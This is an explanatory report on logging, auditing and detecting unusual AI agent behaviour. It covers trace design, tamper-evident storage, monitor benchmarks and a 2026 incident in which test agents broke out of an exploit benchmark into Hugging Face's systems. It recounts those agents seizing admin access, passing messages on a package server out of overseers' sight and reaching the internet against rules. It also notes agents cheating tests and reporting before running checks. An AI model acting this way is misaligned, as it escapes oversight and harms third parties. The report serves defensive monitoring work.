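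| Mail service | The harness puts it in a header on the message | Recipient, size and time of delivery |
| Network | Usually can't read it, because the traffic is encrypted | One large upload to the mail service; the only other large uploads were prompts to the model's server |

An investigator who searches for the identifier gets the entries from the first four logs in a single list. She has to match the network entries by machine, time and destination, which requires accurate clocks. The session made about 35 calls a minute, so if a clock were a minute slow, she could match a transfer to a call about 35 places from the right one.

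Because the identifier is only a label, someone with a stolen key could omit it or copy an old one. The database should therefore also log the credential it checked. A query under the agent's account without a valid identifier is worth an alert.

Joining logs is harder when several companies hold them. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and retrieve their credit histories, where the records are spread among organisations that don't share them. A company that rents an agent should therefore ask before signing the contract whether the supplier will export traces. According to OpenTelemetry's May 2026 post, VS Code Copilot already exported traces, while Claude Code exported measurements and events and had traces in beta.

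### Why the agent's own account is not enough

At the end of the odd session, the agent might write, "I answered the customer's question and sent the requested information." If the ticket had asked for the file, this would be true, but it leaves out the 4,000 records. A model can also make mistakes, such as reporting that it checked an address when it made no call to do so. Its written reasoning, if the supplier makes it available, may hint at what the agent was trying to do, but it can leave out something that influenced the decision.

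Some tools reconstruct missing reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish these reconstructions from reasoning the agent produced. A reconstruction may help an investigator form a theory, but it isn't evidence of what happened.

The harness's log is more reliable than the model's own account because ordinary code writes it, but it covers only calls that pass through the harness. For example, if a coding agent runs one shell command that starts a script, and the script sends 200 queries to a database, the harness records only one tool call while the database records all 200 queries.

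The operating system can fill part of this gap. AgentSight, one of the tools in Wang and colleagues' survey, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's core when chosen events occur. AgentSight observes, from outside the agent software, an agent's exchanges with the model and their effects on the system. OpenTelemetry (2026) has announced version 1.0 of a more general eBPF tool, which monitors Linux applications without changes to their source code.

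Records made outside the agent software usually lack context, such as the ticket behind a request. For security, a company needs records from both inside and outside the software, but Wang and colleagues found that most approaches record from inside and only a few also record from outside.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

A company that assumes breach needs a log store that doesn't allow changes to old entries. The agent's machine should send its entries to a collector on another machine. Only the collector should have a credential for the store, and that credential should only allow adding entries. The database, mail service and cloud account should send their logs by separate routes, so a fault in the harness affects only one of the records.

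The store can also lock each entry until a set date. Some storage services offer a weaker lock that chosen administrators can lift and a stricter one that nobody can. The weaker lock helps if the company stores something by mistake, but an intruder with one of those administrators' accounts could lift it too.

Append-only storage doesn't help if an entry is false when it arrives, or never arrives. Numbering the entries in each session shows some losses, since a jump from 211 to 213 means entry 212 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal that the software has stopped sending entries altogether, so the company still needs the regular "still running" entries.

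Hash chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint. The store calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

A toy version shows how this works. Take the previous fingerprint, multiply it by 7, add the number of records in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Start from 1, and suppose that three entries report 19, 19 and 18 records. The fingerprints are:

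- 7 × 1 + 19 = 26
- 7 × 26 + 19 = 201
- 7 × 201 + 18 = 1,425, which leaves 425

If someone changes the second entry from 19 records to 3, its fingerprint becomes 185 and the last fingerprint becomes 313, which doesn't match the stored 425. In this toy version, anyone could find another set of entries that gives 425. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

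An intruder who controls the store could still recalculate every fingerprint after the changed entry. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain that ends in 201. The company therefore needs to copy the latest fingerprint once a minute to somewhere else, such as an account with different administrators. The intruder could then rewrite at most the last minute or so of entries without leaving a mismatch.

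A chain can make it harder to delete personal data, because removing a ticket's text would break every later fingerprint. The company can avoid this by keeping the text in the content store and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. But short texts such as e-mail addresses are easy to guess from their fingerprints, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every customer's address and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each text before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, if the company deletes the number along with the text.

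### Privacy and leaked secrets

An investigator needs logged content to tell whether the billing agent followed a customer's ticket, followed a user's request or acted without being asked. Wang and colleagues note that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded. The argument against turning on content logging is that a full log contains whatever the agent has read.

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do many things for people, information about the agents may amount to information about those people. The billing agent's log would contain customers' complaints, payment problems and addresses. A personal assistant's log might contain nearly everything its user did that day. Governments or companies could use such logs for surveillance.

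Secrets can leak into logs as well as alert messages. If a coding agent opens a configuration file that contains a database password, full capture copies the password into the log. A filter that removes text resembling a key will miss ordinary-looking passwords. A more reliable filter compares each entry with the passwords and keys the company currently uses and removes exact matches. This filter needs access to the secrets, so it needs strong protection. If a secret reaches the log anyway, the company should replace the secret, because deleting the entry doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

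Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail people can see. At the billing company, managers could see daily totals. Engineers who tune alert rules could see traces in which a code replaces each customer's name. If the same customer always gets the same code, the engineers can still see that one session opened 4,000 different accounts. An investigator could see names and ticket text after giving an incident number, and the store would log what she opened.

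A company shouldn't count on its model supplier to keep a copy of the content. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some suppliers offered business customers a no-logging option, under which Google, for example, kept logs for only 72 hours.

### How much storage a full log needs

Suppose that the billing agent's standing instructions, tool list and ticket take up 10 kilobytes (KB), and that each tool call and its result add 2 KB. The harness resends everything each time, so a session with n tool calls sends n + 1 prompts, which grow from 10 KB to 10 + 2n KB. Together they take up:

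(n + 1)(10 + n) KB

Ordinary sessions of 3 to 8 calls produce an average of about 103 KB of prompts each, so a thousand sessions a day produce about 103 megabytes (MB). If the company stores each piece of text only once, a session of n calls needs 10 + 2n KB, which brings the daily total down to about 21 MB. The structured records add about 13 MB, assuming 13 spans of 1 KB per session. The total is 34 MB a day, or roughly 12 gigabytes (GB) a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

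Storing every prompt in full becomes wasteful in long sessions, because the total grows with the square of the number of calls. The unusual session, with 212 calls, would take up 47 MB, nearly half as much as all the day's ordinary sessions combined. Storing each piece of text once would reduce that to 0.4 MB.

Coding agents make many more calls. Suppose a large company runs 10,000 coding sessions a day with 200 calls each. The first prompt in each session is 40 KB, and each later call adds 5 KB. Storing the full prompt for every call would take about 1,100 GB a day, while storing each piece of text once would take about 10 GB. If a searchable log service charged 50 cents per GB, the company would pay about $540 a day to store full prompts, or about $5 to store each piece of text once.

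Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a bank with many agents. If a bank did log all of this, much of the storage cost would come from repeated text that it could avoid storing. It would still have to pay to search, protect and review the logs.

### Sampling, redaction and short retention

A company can keep less content in several ways, and each would hamper a later investigation differently.

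| Method | Main benefit | What an investigator may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random 1% of sessions | Removes 99% of the content | Almost every harmful session |
| Keep content only from unusual sessions | Removes most of the content | Harmful sessions that looked normal |
| Redact names and secrets | Reduces the harm if the log leaks | Details that turn out to matter |
| Delete content after 30 days | Limits how much a leak can expose | The content of sessions that were harmful more than 30 days before anyone noticed |

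Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match the amount of monitoring to each agent's risk rather than recording every reasoning step or tool call. They point to network monitoring, where engineers may log one packet in every thousand. That works for large transfers because they consist of many packets. With 3,000 packets, the chance of logging at least one is about 95%. But if the billing company logged one tool call in a thousand, it would have only a 19% chance of recording any of the odd session's 212 calls and a 0.1% chance of recording the e-mail.

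Random sampling of whole sessions has a similar problem. If 10 sessions in 100,000 are harmful, a 1% sample has about a 90% chance of missing all ten (0.99^10). Tool-call records without content are so small that leaving them out saves the billing company only about 5.5 MB a day. That is little reason to omit them, even though Srikumar and Nguyen are right that an agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications.

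Selecting unusual sessions works better than random sampling if the software decides after each session ends, because an unusual session can look like any other at the start. A company could hold all content for a few days, then keep it longer only for sessions with an alert, a refused attempt, a new destination or an unusual number of calls, plus a small random sample. It would still lose sessions with none of these signs, such as one in which the agent mailed a single record to the wrong customer.

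A 30-day retention limit covers many intrusions, since Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days. It would be too short for a typical espionage case, where the median was 122 days. The billing company could reasonably keep redacted content for six months and structured records for at least a year. Storage costs hardly matter at this size, so the choice depends mainly on how much harm a leak could do.

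Wang and colleagues propose testing such choices by removing one type of record at a time and checking whether analysts can still reach the right conclusion. The billing company could try this with a few simulated incidents. If investigators did just as well without full database results, it could keep only the record counts.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

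Article 19 covers providers, which develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under the control of deployers, the organisations that use the system. It also requires deployers to monitor the system and report serious incidents. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

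These duties don't apply yet. The EU Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

An agent that only answers billing questions would probably not be high-risk, but it might become so if the company also used it to judge customers' creditworthiness. Deleting its logs after 30 days could then break the law. It is less clear whether the six-month minimum would cover every prompt and response or only the records needed to trace what the system did. A company that captures full content automatically should get legal advice before deleting it early.

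When a company rents an agent, it and the supplier each hold some of the logs. Articles 19 and 26 cover logs "under their control", so each would have to keep its own. The articles don't require a shared identifier, so the two companies need to agree on one in their contract.

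## Detecting unusual agent behaviour, 2025 and 2026

Companies and researchers use four kinds of detector to examine AI agents' traces and determine when to raise an alert. Fixed rules look for an event or a limit that someone chose in advance. Numerical baselines compare counts with their usual range. Call-order checks compare a session's sequence of tool calls with earlier sequences. Model-based reviewers are language models that read a trace and judge whether the activity is acceptable.

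The table applies each kind to the hypothetical billing agent's odd session, with its 211 customer look-ups and one e-mail.

| Detector | What it needs | Running cost | When it would flag the odd session | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (more than 50 records) | Someone to choose the limit | Almost nothing | Third call, after 5 seconds | 49 records in each of 82 sessions |
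| Numerical baseline (calls per session) | A history of normal sessions | Almost nothing | Tenth call, after 17 seconds | One record mailed to the wrong customer |
| Call-order check | Many normal traces | Little, unless a model also checks the content | At the e-mail, after six minutes, if at all | Harmful work in a familiar order |
| Model-based reviewer | The trace with its content, and the company's policy | About 5,000 tokens for an ordinary session | Whenever it next reads the trace | Harm that resembles legitimate work |

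### Rules and counts

Fixed rules work best for actions that an agent almost never has a good reason to take. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists one rule for commands that search for private keys or passwords, and another for programs that hide data inside ordinary-looking files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, Google also monitors agents for connections to known bad internet addresses. A rule against searching for keys would cause few false alarms for the billing agent, which never needs to do it, but a coding agent that sets up cloud servers might search for keys every day.

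A rule can also require two events in order. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, give the example of sensitive data entering an agent's context, followed by an outbound transfer. A rule for the billing agent might match an e-mail to a new domain only if the agent had already read more than ten records. It would then ignore most replies to customers who write from a new address, but it would also miss a theft of ten or fewer records.

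Rules can use only what the log contains. In one set of traces that Zhang and colleagues used, the log identified browser clicks by number and omitted the button's text, so a rule could not have distinguished a click on "Cancel" from a click on "Delete".

A numerical baseline replaces the chosen limit with one calculated from past sessions, as in Denning's model. It can catch loops and sudden bursts of activity that nobody thought to describe. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* warns that companies that turn on anomaly detection without a baseline get too many false alarms or miss real problems. A new agent has no past sessions, so the billing company would need fixed limits for the first few weeks. Someone should check a sample of the sessions from those weeks before they become the baseline.

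### TraceAegis and the order of tool calls

In 1996, Forrest and colleagues published a method that learned which system calls follow which in a program. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents, but also uses the request and result of each tool call. It needs only the tool calls recorded at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so a company could use it on a rented agent without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

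The main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It calls one tool for a list of valid symptom words and a second for recommended departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call them in either order. With 18 departments, the agent can call one, two or three of them in 5,220 different sequences, so a detector that learned whole sequences would keep encountering new ones that were harmless.

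TraceAegis avoids this by breaking sequences into smaller units:

1. The program gives each tool a level, starting with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal trace. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each come third in some traces, so both start at level 3.
2. It adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. If one tool's level falls, the program rechecks every trace that contains the tool.
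3. It splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The example becomes "symptom words, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "symptom words, recommendation, psychiatry".
4. A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
5. The model merges the rules for units with the same tools, giving "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". It drops conditions that appear in few examples.

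The program splits a new trace the same way. If it finds a unit that never occurred in the normal traces, it flags the session. Otherwise, a language model checks the conditions and flags the session if, for example, the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal traces contained a new and malicious sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The table compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 on its own with TraceAegis running on the same model. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score, with a maximum of 1. The false-alarm counts are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, assuming the test included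 300 normal traces, which is consistent with the published accuracy.

| Agent | Detector | Abnormal traces caught (of 300) | False alarms (of 300) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Model alone | 233 | 15 | 0.850 |
| Clinic | TraceAegis | 289 | 10 | 0.965 |
| Purchasing | Model alone | 227 | 12 | 0.842 |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 280 | 21 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis caught many more anomalies in both cases but raised more false alarms on the purchasing agent. There it caught all 150 traces with a new sequence and missed 20 of the 150 with wrong content. Splitting the traces mattered most. The clinic score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without it, and to 0.908 without the rules about content.

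Half the test traces were abnormal, so the measured precision is far higher than it would be in normal use. The clinic result implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.3%. If 10 of the billing agent's next 100,000 sessions were harmful, the same rates would give about 3,300 false alerts and 9.6 true ones. Precision would be about 0.3%, with 33 false alerts a day.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 traces (94%) in which the company's testers had disturbed the agent's usual workflow. In one, the agent wrote its report before running the checks the report should have covered. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this trial, so the detection rate is hard to judge.

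All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which is the easiest case for a check on order. TraceAegis also never discards a relationship it has learned, so if one harmful session gets into the normal traces, the program will keep accepting the same sequence until someone removes that session and rebuilds the model.

It might also miss the unusual billing session. Splitting a trace removes repetition, so 211 look-ups and one e-mail become 211 copies of the unit "look up customer, send e-mail". That unit would be familiar if the agent sometimes answers a ticket after a single look-up. The second check could still detect that the e-mail didn't go to the customer, but only if the learned rule includes the recipient. For that check, the model is instructed to tolerate extra items, so it might ignore the other 3,999 customers. Counting the records would catch this.

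### Model-based reviewers

A language model can assess a session unlike any it has seen before. Given the billing trace and the company's policy, it could flag that the policy covers replies to customers but the file went to an unknown domain. It would need the ticket and the tool arguments, which the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out by default.

Reading every session can be cheap. An ordinary billing session contains about 21 KB of text, or roughly 5,000 tokens, so reading a thousand sessions a day would cost about $15 at an assumed $3 per million tokens. At the same price, reading the large company's 10,000 coding sessions a day, which total 2.6 billion tokens, would cost about $7,800. The cost rises further if the reviewer must check each call before it runs, because the reviewer rereads much of the trace each time.

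Accuracy is a harder problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contained one acceptable and one unacceptable response to the same kind of task. The unacceptable ones fell into three groups:

- breaches of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code
- answers that a hint or a user's opinion had pushed in the wrong direction
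- attempts to pass a test without doing the task

Models that missed less generally raised more false alarms. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.54, so differences in one rate account for only about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the other. Some models are therefore better reviewers than others. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, for example, had a comparatively good balance of the two errors, while many others did worse on both.

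Changing the instructions was less helpful. When Yang and colleagues told the models to quote evidence for any accusation, the models missed fewer breaches of safety rules but flagged many more harmless responses. The researchers suspect that the request encourages models to read too much into suspicious-looking text. An engineer who receives an alert still needs the evidence. A company could ask for it in a separate step, after the verdict, but would have to test whether this avoids the problem.

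Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better reviewer. After training on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on that problem fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But its miss rate on attempts to cheat on coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. When it was trained on all three groups, with 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of those attempts. Training a reviewer on past incidents could therefore make it worse at noticing new kinds.

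The benchmark consists of answers, code and written reasoning rather than long records of tool calls. It mostly covers cheaper models, and newer ones have since replaced some of them. Its exact error rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform on billing sessions. The trade-off probably still applies, because any reviewer has to decide how much suspicion justifies an alert.

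### Cheap checks first, then a model

Zhang and colleagues use rules to decide which actions a model should examine. Before an agent acts, the rules check the pending action and the earlier trace. If a rule matches, a model reads the recent trace and the task, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the whole run.

A second model writes the rules. It starts with one rule that selects every action capable of changing something or sending information out. In each round, it looks at missed incidents and false alarms and proposes new rules and new instructions for the reviewer. The system keeps a proposal only if it raises this score:

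J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

After five rounds on the training runs, the detection rate was 95%, the false-alarm rate was 7.5%, and token use had fallen from 34,300 to 15,700 per run. The score was therefore 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829.

This score gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. That would be a poor choice for the billing agent, and the company should give false alarms much more weight. In 100,000 sessions, one more point of detection catches an extra tenth of an incident on average, while one more point of false alarms adds about a thousand alerts.

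The test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, of which 81 were harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the reviewer.

| Method | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Refined rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

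The refined system used 69% fewer tokens than a review of every action and halved the false alarms, but it caught fewer harmful runs. Reviewing every action caught ten harmful runs that the refined system missed. In five of them, the rules did not flag the important action, and in the other five, the reviewer saw it but judged it too mildly.

The false-alarm figure comes from 4 of 68 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the refined system flagged 24.2% of harmless runs, even though many of the tasks in that set had also appeared in training. The researchers had also excluded runs whose labels disagreed, which probably made the test easier than real work.

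The detection rate depends partly on refusals. The reviewing model's provider sometimes blocked a request, apparently because the trace contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Of the refined system's 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal. Without those 14, the system would have caught at least 55.6% of harmful runs. A refusal is a sensible reason for a person to look at the run, but the alert can't include an explanation of what was wrong.

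Zhang and colleagues also ran two multi-agent simulations, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs. The system caught every attack, raised no false alarms and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full review. Most of the saving came from harmless runs, in which the rules almost never matched. The researchers acknowledge that future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are likely to be the hard cases.

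Google offers a service with a similar design. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. A lightweight statistical pass scans all the traffic and picks out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. If a case needs a closer look, a third layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments.

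In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the number of calls and the repetition, and the second identifies systematic copying. The resulting finding, "Resource exhaustion", has critical severity and a probability of 95%, and includes a recommendation to limit or block the user's access to the tool.

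The example illustrates the method usefully, but "critical" seems too strong on this evidence. An employee preparing an annual stock count might make the same request. The trace shows that the agent copied the catalogue, but not whether the user had permission to have it. Google says it is working on letting customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, which would let a company add exceptions for cases like this.

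The first layer would almost certainly pick out the odd billing session, but a session that mailed one record to the wrong customer would look normal and never reach the model. If the first layer passed on 90% of harmful sessions and the model recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 81%. The billing company could afford to have a model read every session, but the model would then see many more harmless sessions and could wrongly flag more of them.

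According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service runs its analysis outside the agent's workflow and doesn't slow it down. To block later calls, an application has to fetch the findings and act on them. The service covers only agents that use Google's Python development kit and run on its platform, and the customer must record prompts and responses. Agents that don't meet these requirements don't appear in the list of monitored agents, so the list isn't a full inventory. The overview gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

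### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published unusually detailed results from its staff's use of agents. Its detector reconstructed the order of events in each session and looked mainly for people using agents for hacking or other unauthorised activity. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector flagged.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
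| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore about 3.4%. If all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, it would rise to 8%. At ten minutes per session, the review would take about 102 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case. Snowflake cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, since the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The company doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined in total, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate or miss rate.

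Most of the flagged work, which included security reviews, permission checks, troubleshooting and telemetry analysis, used the same methods as an attack. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out who can open the payroll database. The agent lists the accounts, tests their permissions and reads the configuration. An intruder looking for a way in might make the same calls.

Snowflake found that neither the method an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Raising the confidence threshold for alerts would therefore not have separated the two groups well. Reviewers needed to know who had set the objective, whether that person had authority, whether the agent had stayed within the request, and what effect its actions had. In the payroll example, an approved security review assigned to that engineer would largely explain the agent's calls. The same calls would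 be alarming if a salesperson had asked the agent to repair a spreadsheet.

Much of this information is kept outside the trace, in ticket systems, staff directories and lists of approved tests. Wang and colleagues similarly say that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. An action's effect isn't enough to decide a case either, because Snowflake's confirmed detections included attempts that its controls had blocked.

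In a later version of the post, Snowflake no longer gives the figures for the 610 sessions. It describes a two-stage system in which a light model screens every session and a stronger one assesses the flagged sessions with additional context, such as people's roles and the authorised scope of their work. The company reports two trials:

- In about 6,000 sessions by staff who test its security, the system at first found risky activity by every participant. It issued no alerts once it took account of what they had permission to do.
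- In about 12,000 sessions by engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary development work that resembled a search for machines on a network.

One correct result out of three can't be compared with 21 out of 610, because the later trial counts people instead of sessions and covers a different group. Three cases are also too few to estimate precision. The first trial shows only that authorisation can suppress alerts, so a security tester who abused an approved test might also avoid triggering one.

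Snowflake says the newer system now processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. About one of those 36 would be real if precision were still 3.4%, and twelve if it were one in three. The company doesn't say which is closer, although in the trials three other models reviewed every session and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed.

### Do agents have a normal?

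Every method that learns from past sessions relies on future sessions being similar. Critics object that agents choose their own steps, and that a new model, tool or task can suddenly change their behaviour. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 77% of respondents to a survey by the security vendor Salt said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed.

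Another vendor's survey suggests that security staff find it difficult to establish what is normal for AI agents. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, reports that 46% of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at this. About two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that the 525 respondents all worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

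The survey answers are people's opinions of their own organisations, and Abnormal AI benefits if customers think the problem is serious and solvable. The survey also doesn't show that agents are inherently unpredictable. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the company, told IT Brew that organisations don't have a good grasp of which agents they have or how to govern them. A company can't establish a baseline for an agent it doesn't know about, even if the agent behaves consistently. People's behaviour can be irregular too. A healthcare security leader told Help Net Security that an authorised user might log in several times in three months and then stay away for a year.

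One reply to the objection is to keep a separate baseline for each task. Suppose the billing company gives its agent a second job, checking large business accounts. Each day the agent handles 950 ordinary tickets, which involve about 3 records each with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 account checks, which involve about 30 records each with a standard deviation of 5. The combined data have a mean of 4.35 records and a standard deviation of about 6.1, so a single limit set 2.58 standard deviations above the mean would be about 20 records. Nearly all the account checks would trigger an alert, but the agent could open 20 records for an ordinary ticket without triggering one.

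Separate baselines give much more useful limits, about 6 records for tickets and 43 for account checks. But the task label must come from the company's own systems, because otherwise someone could write "account check" in a ticket to get the higher limit. Some tasks are also too rare for a reliable baseline. If finance sends three bulk mailings a year, registering each one in advance works better.

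The company could instead compare the agent's actions with its assignment, without needing any history. For an ordinary ticket, the rule might require every record to belong to the customer who wrote. The odd session would break this rule on its first call, which returned 19 records. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ similarly recommends asking whether an operation makes sense for the agent's role and looking at what happened before and after it.

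This is harder when the assignment is vague. If an engineer asks an agent to find out why payments are slow, nobody can list the right records beforehand, so a person or a model has to judge what was reasonable. If the ticket itself asks for 4,000 customer records, the detector must compare the action with what that customer is allowed to request. It also needs a trace that links the request to the result, and only 12.5% of Salt's respondents said they could consistently follow an agent's path from one to the other.

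Companies can also set limits on the average across many sessions or agents, which varies much less than individual sessions do. Suppose someone steals 4,000 records by having the agent open two extra ones in each of 2,000 ticket sessions. Each session would open about five records and stay under the limit of six. But if the agent handled 1,000 tickets a day, the theft would take two days and raise the daily average from 3 records to 5. If the sessions were independent, chance alone would rarely move that average by more than 0.08. In practice, events such as the end of the month would also affect it, so the limit would have to be wider. If the thief spread the same reads evenly over 100 days, the average would rise by only 0.04, which would go unnoticed.

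For groups of agents that work together, AWS recommends measuring how often they exchange messages, how often each workflow runs, how long agents take to respond, and how many errors occur between each pair. It also advises an alert when two agents communicate outside the expected pattern. Such an alert can work even if each agent's steps are hard to predict, because the company usually decides which agents should talk to each other. But an unusual average doesn't identify the session responsible, so someone has to search the traces before deciding what to stop.

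## Alerts around the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were working on, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI hadn't told them to attack anyone outside the test. Its monitoring had raised alerts about the agents in June and early July, but the company didn't connect the alerts to the break-in until 20 July.

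OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, gives times for most events on OpenAI's side. The table combines that report with what Hugging Face has published. All times in this section are in UTC.

| When | Signal | Who saw it, and what they concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses a package server to exchange messages, and agents get disallowed internet access | An OpenAI team; its conclusion isn't reported | No reported change to the tests |
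| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep in the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop | The agents' activity continued |
| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed late on 4 July | Incident responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
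| 11 to 13 July | Signals from several of Hugging Face's security tools | Language models sorted and linked the signals; staff concluded that an intruder was inside | Hugging Face cut network access by 14:14 on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system broke in | OpenAI, as a customer, wondered about its own data | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's responders linked them to ExploitGym | They began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
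| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies saw that they were investigating the same intrusion | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and went public on 21 July |

### What OpenAI knew before it resumed the tests

The package server held software that the test machines were allowed to install. Agents found that they could leave messages there for other agents. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked for a file missing from its task. About two weeks later, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using this message board and saw cases of disallowed internet access. The report doesn't say whether the team told anyone in security.

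The 27 June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see what network services they offer. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server at 20:15 the previous evening. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

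OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the task. Snowflake's reviewers found that most of the suspicious sessions they examined were authorised work. The message board was harder to explain as part of the task, because nobody had designed the test to include one.

The agents kept using the server until it failed under the load late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50, nearly nine days after the agents had gained administrator access. The responders took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the server's maker.

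The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board. The repairs had fixed the flaws responders knew about, but the same models were still attempting the same tests.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or its significance on 5 and 6 July, but the company's on-call responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, Willison (2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and writes that the company deleted the agents' messages after the outage. Someone may have read them first, but rebuilding a server can also delete unread files.

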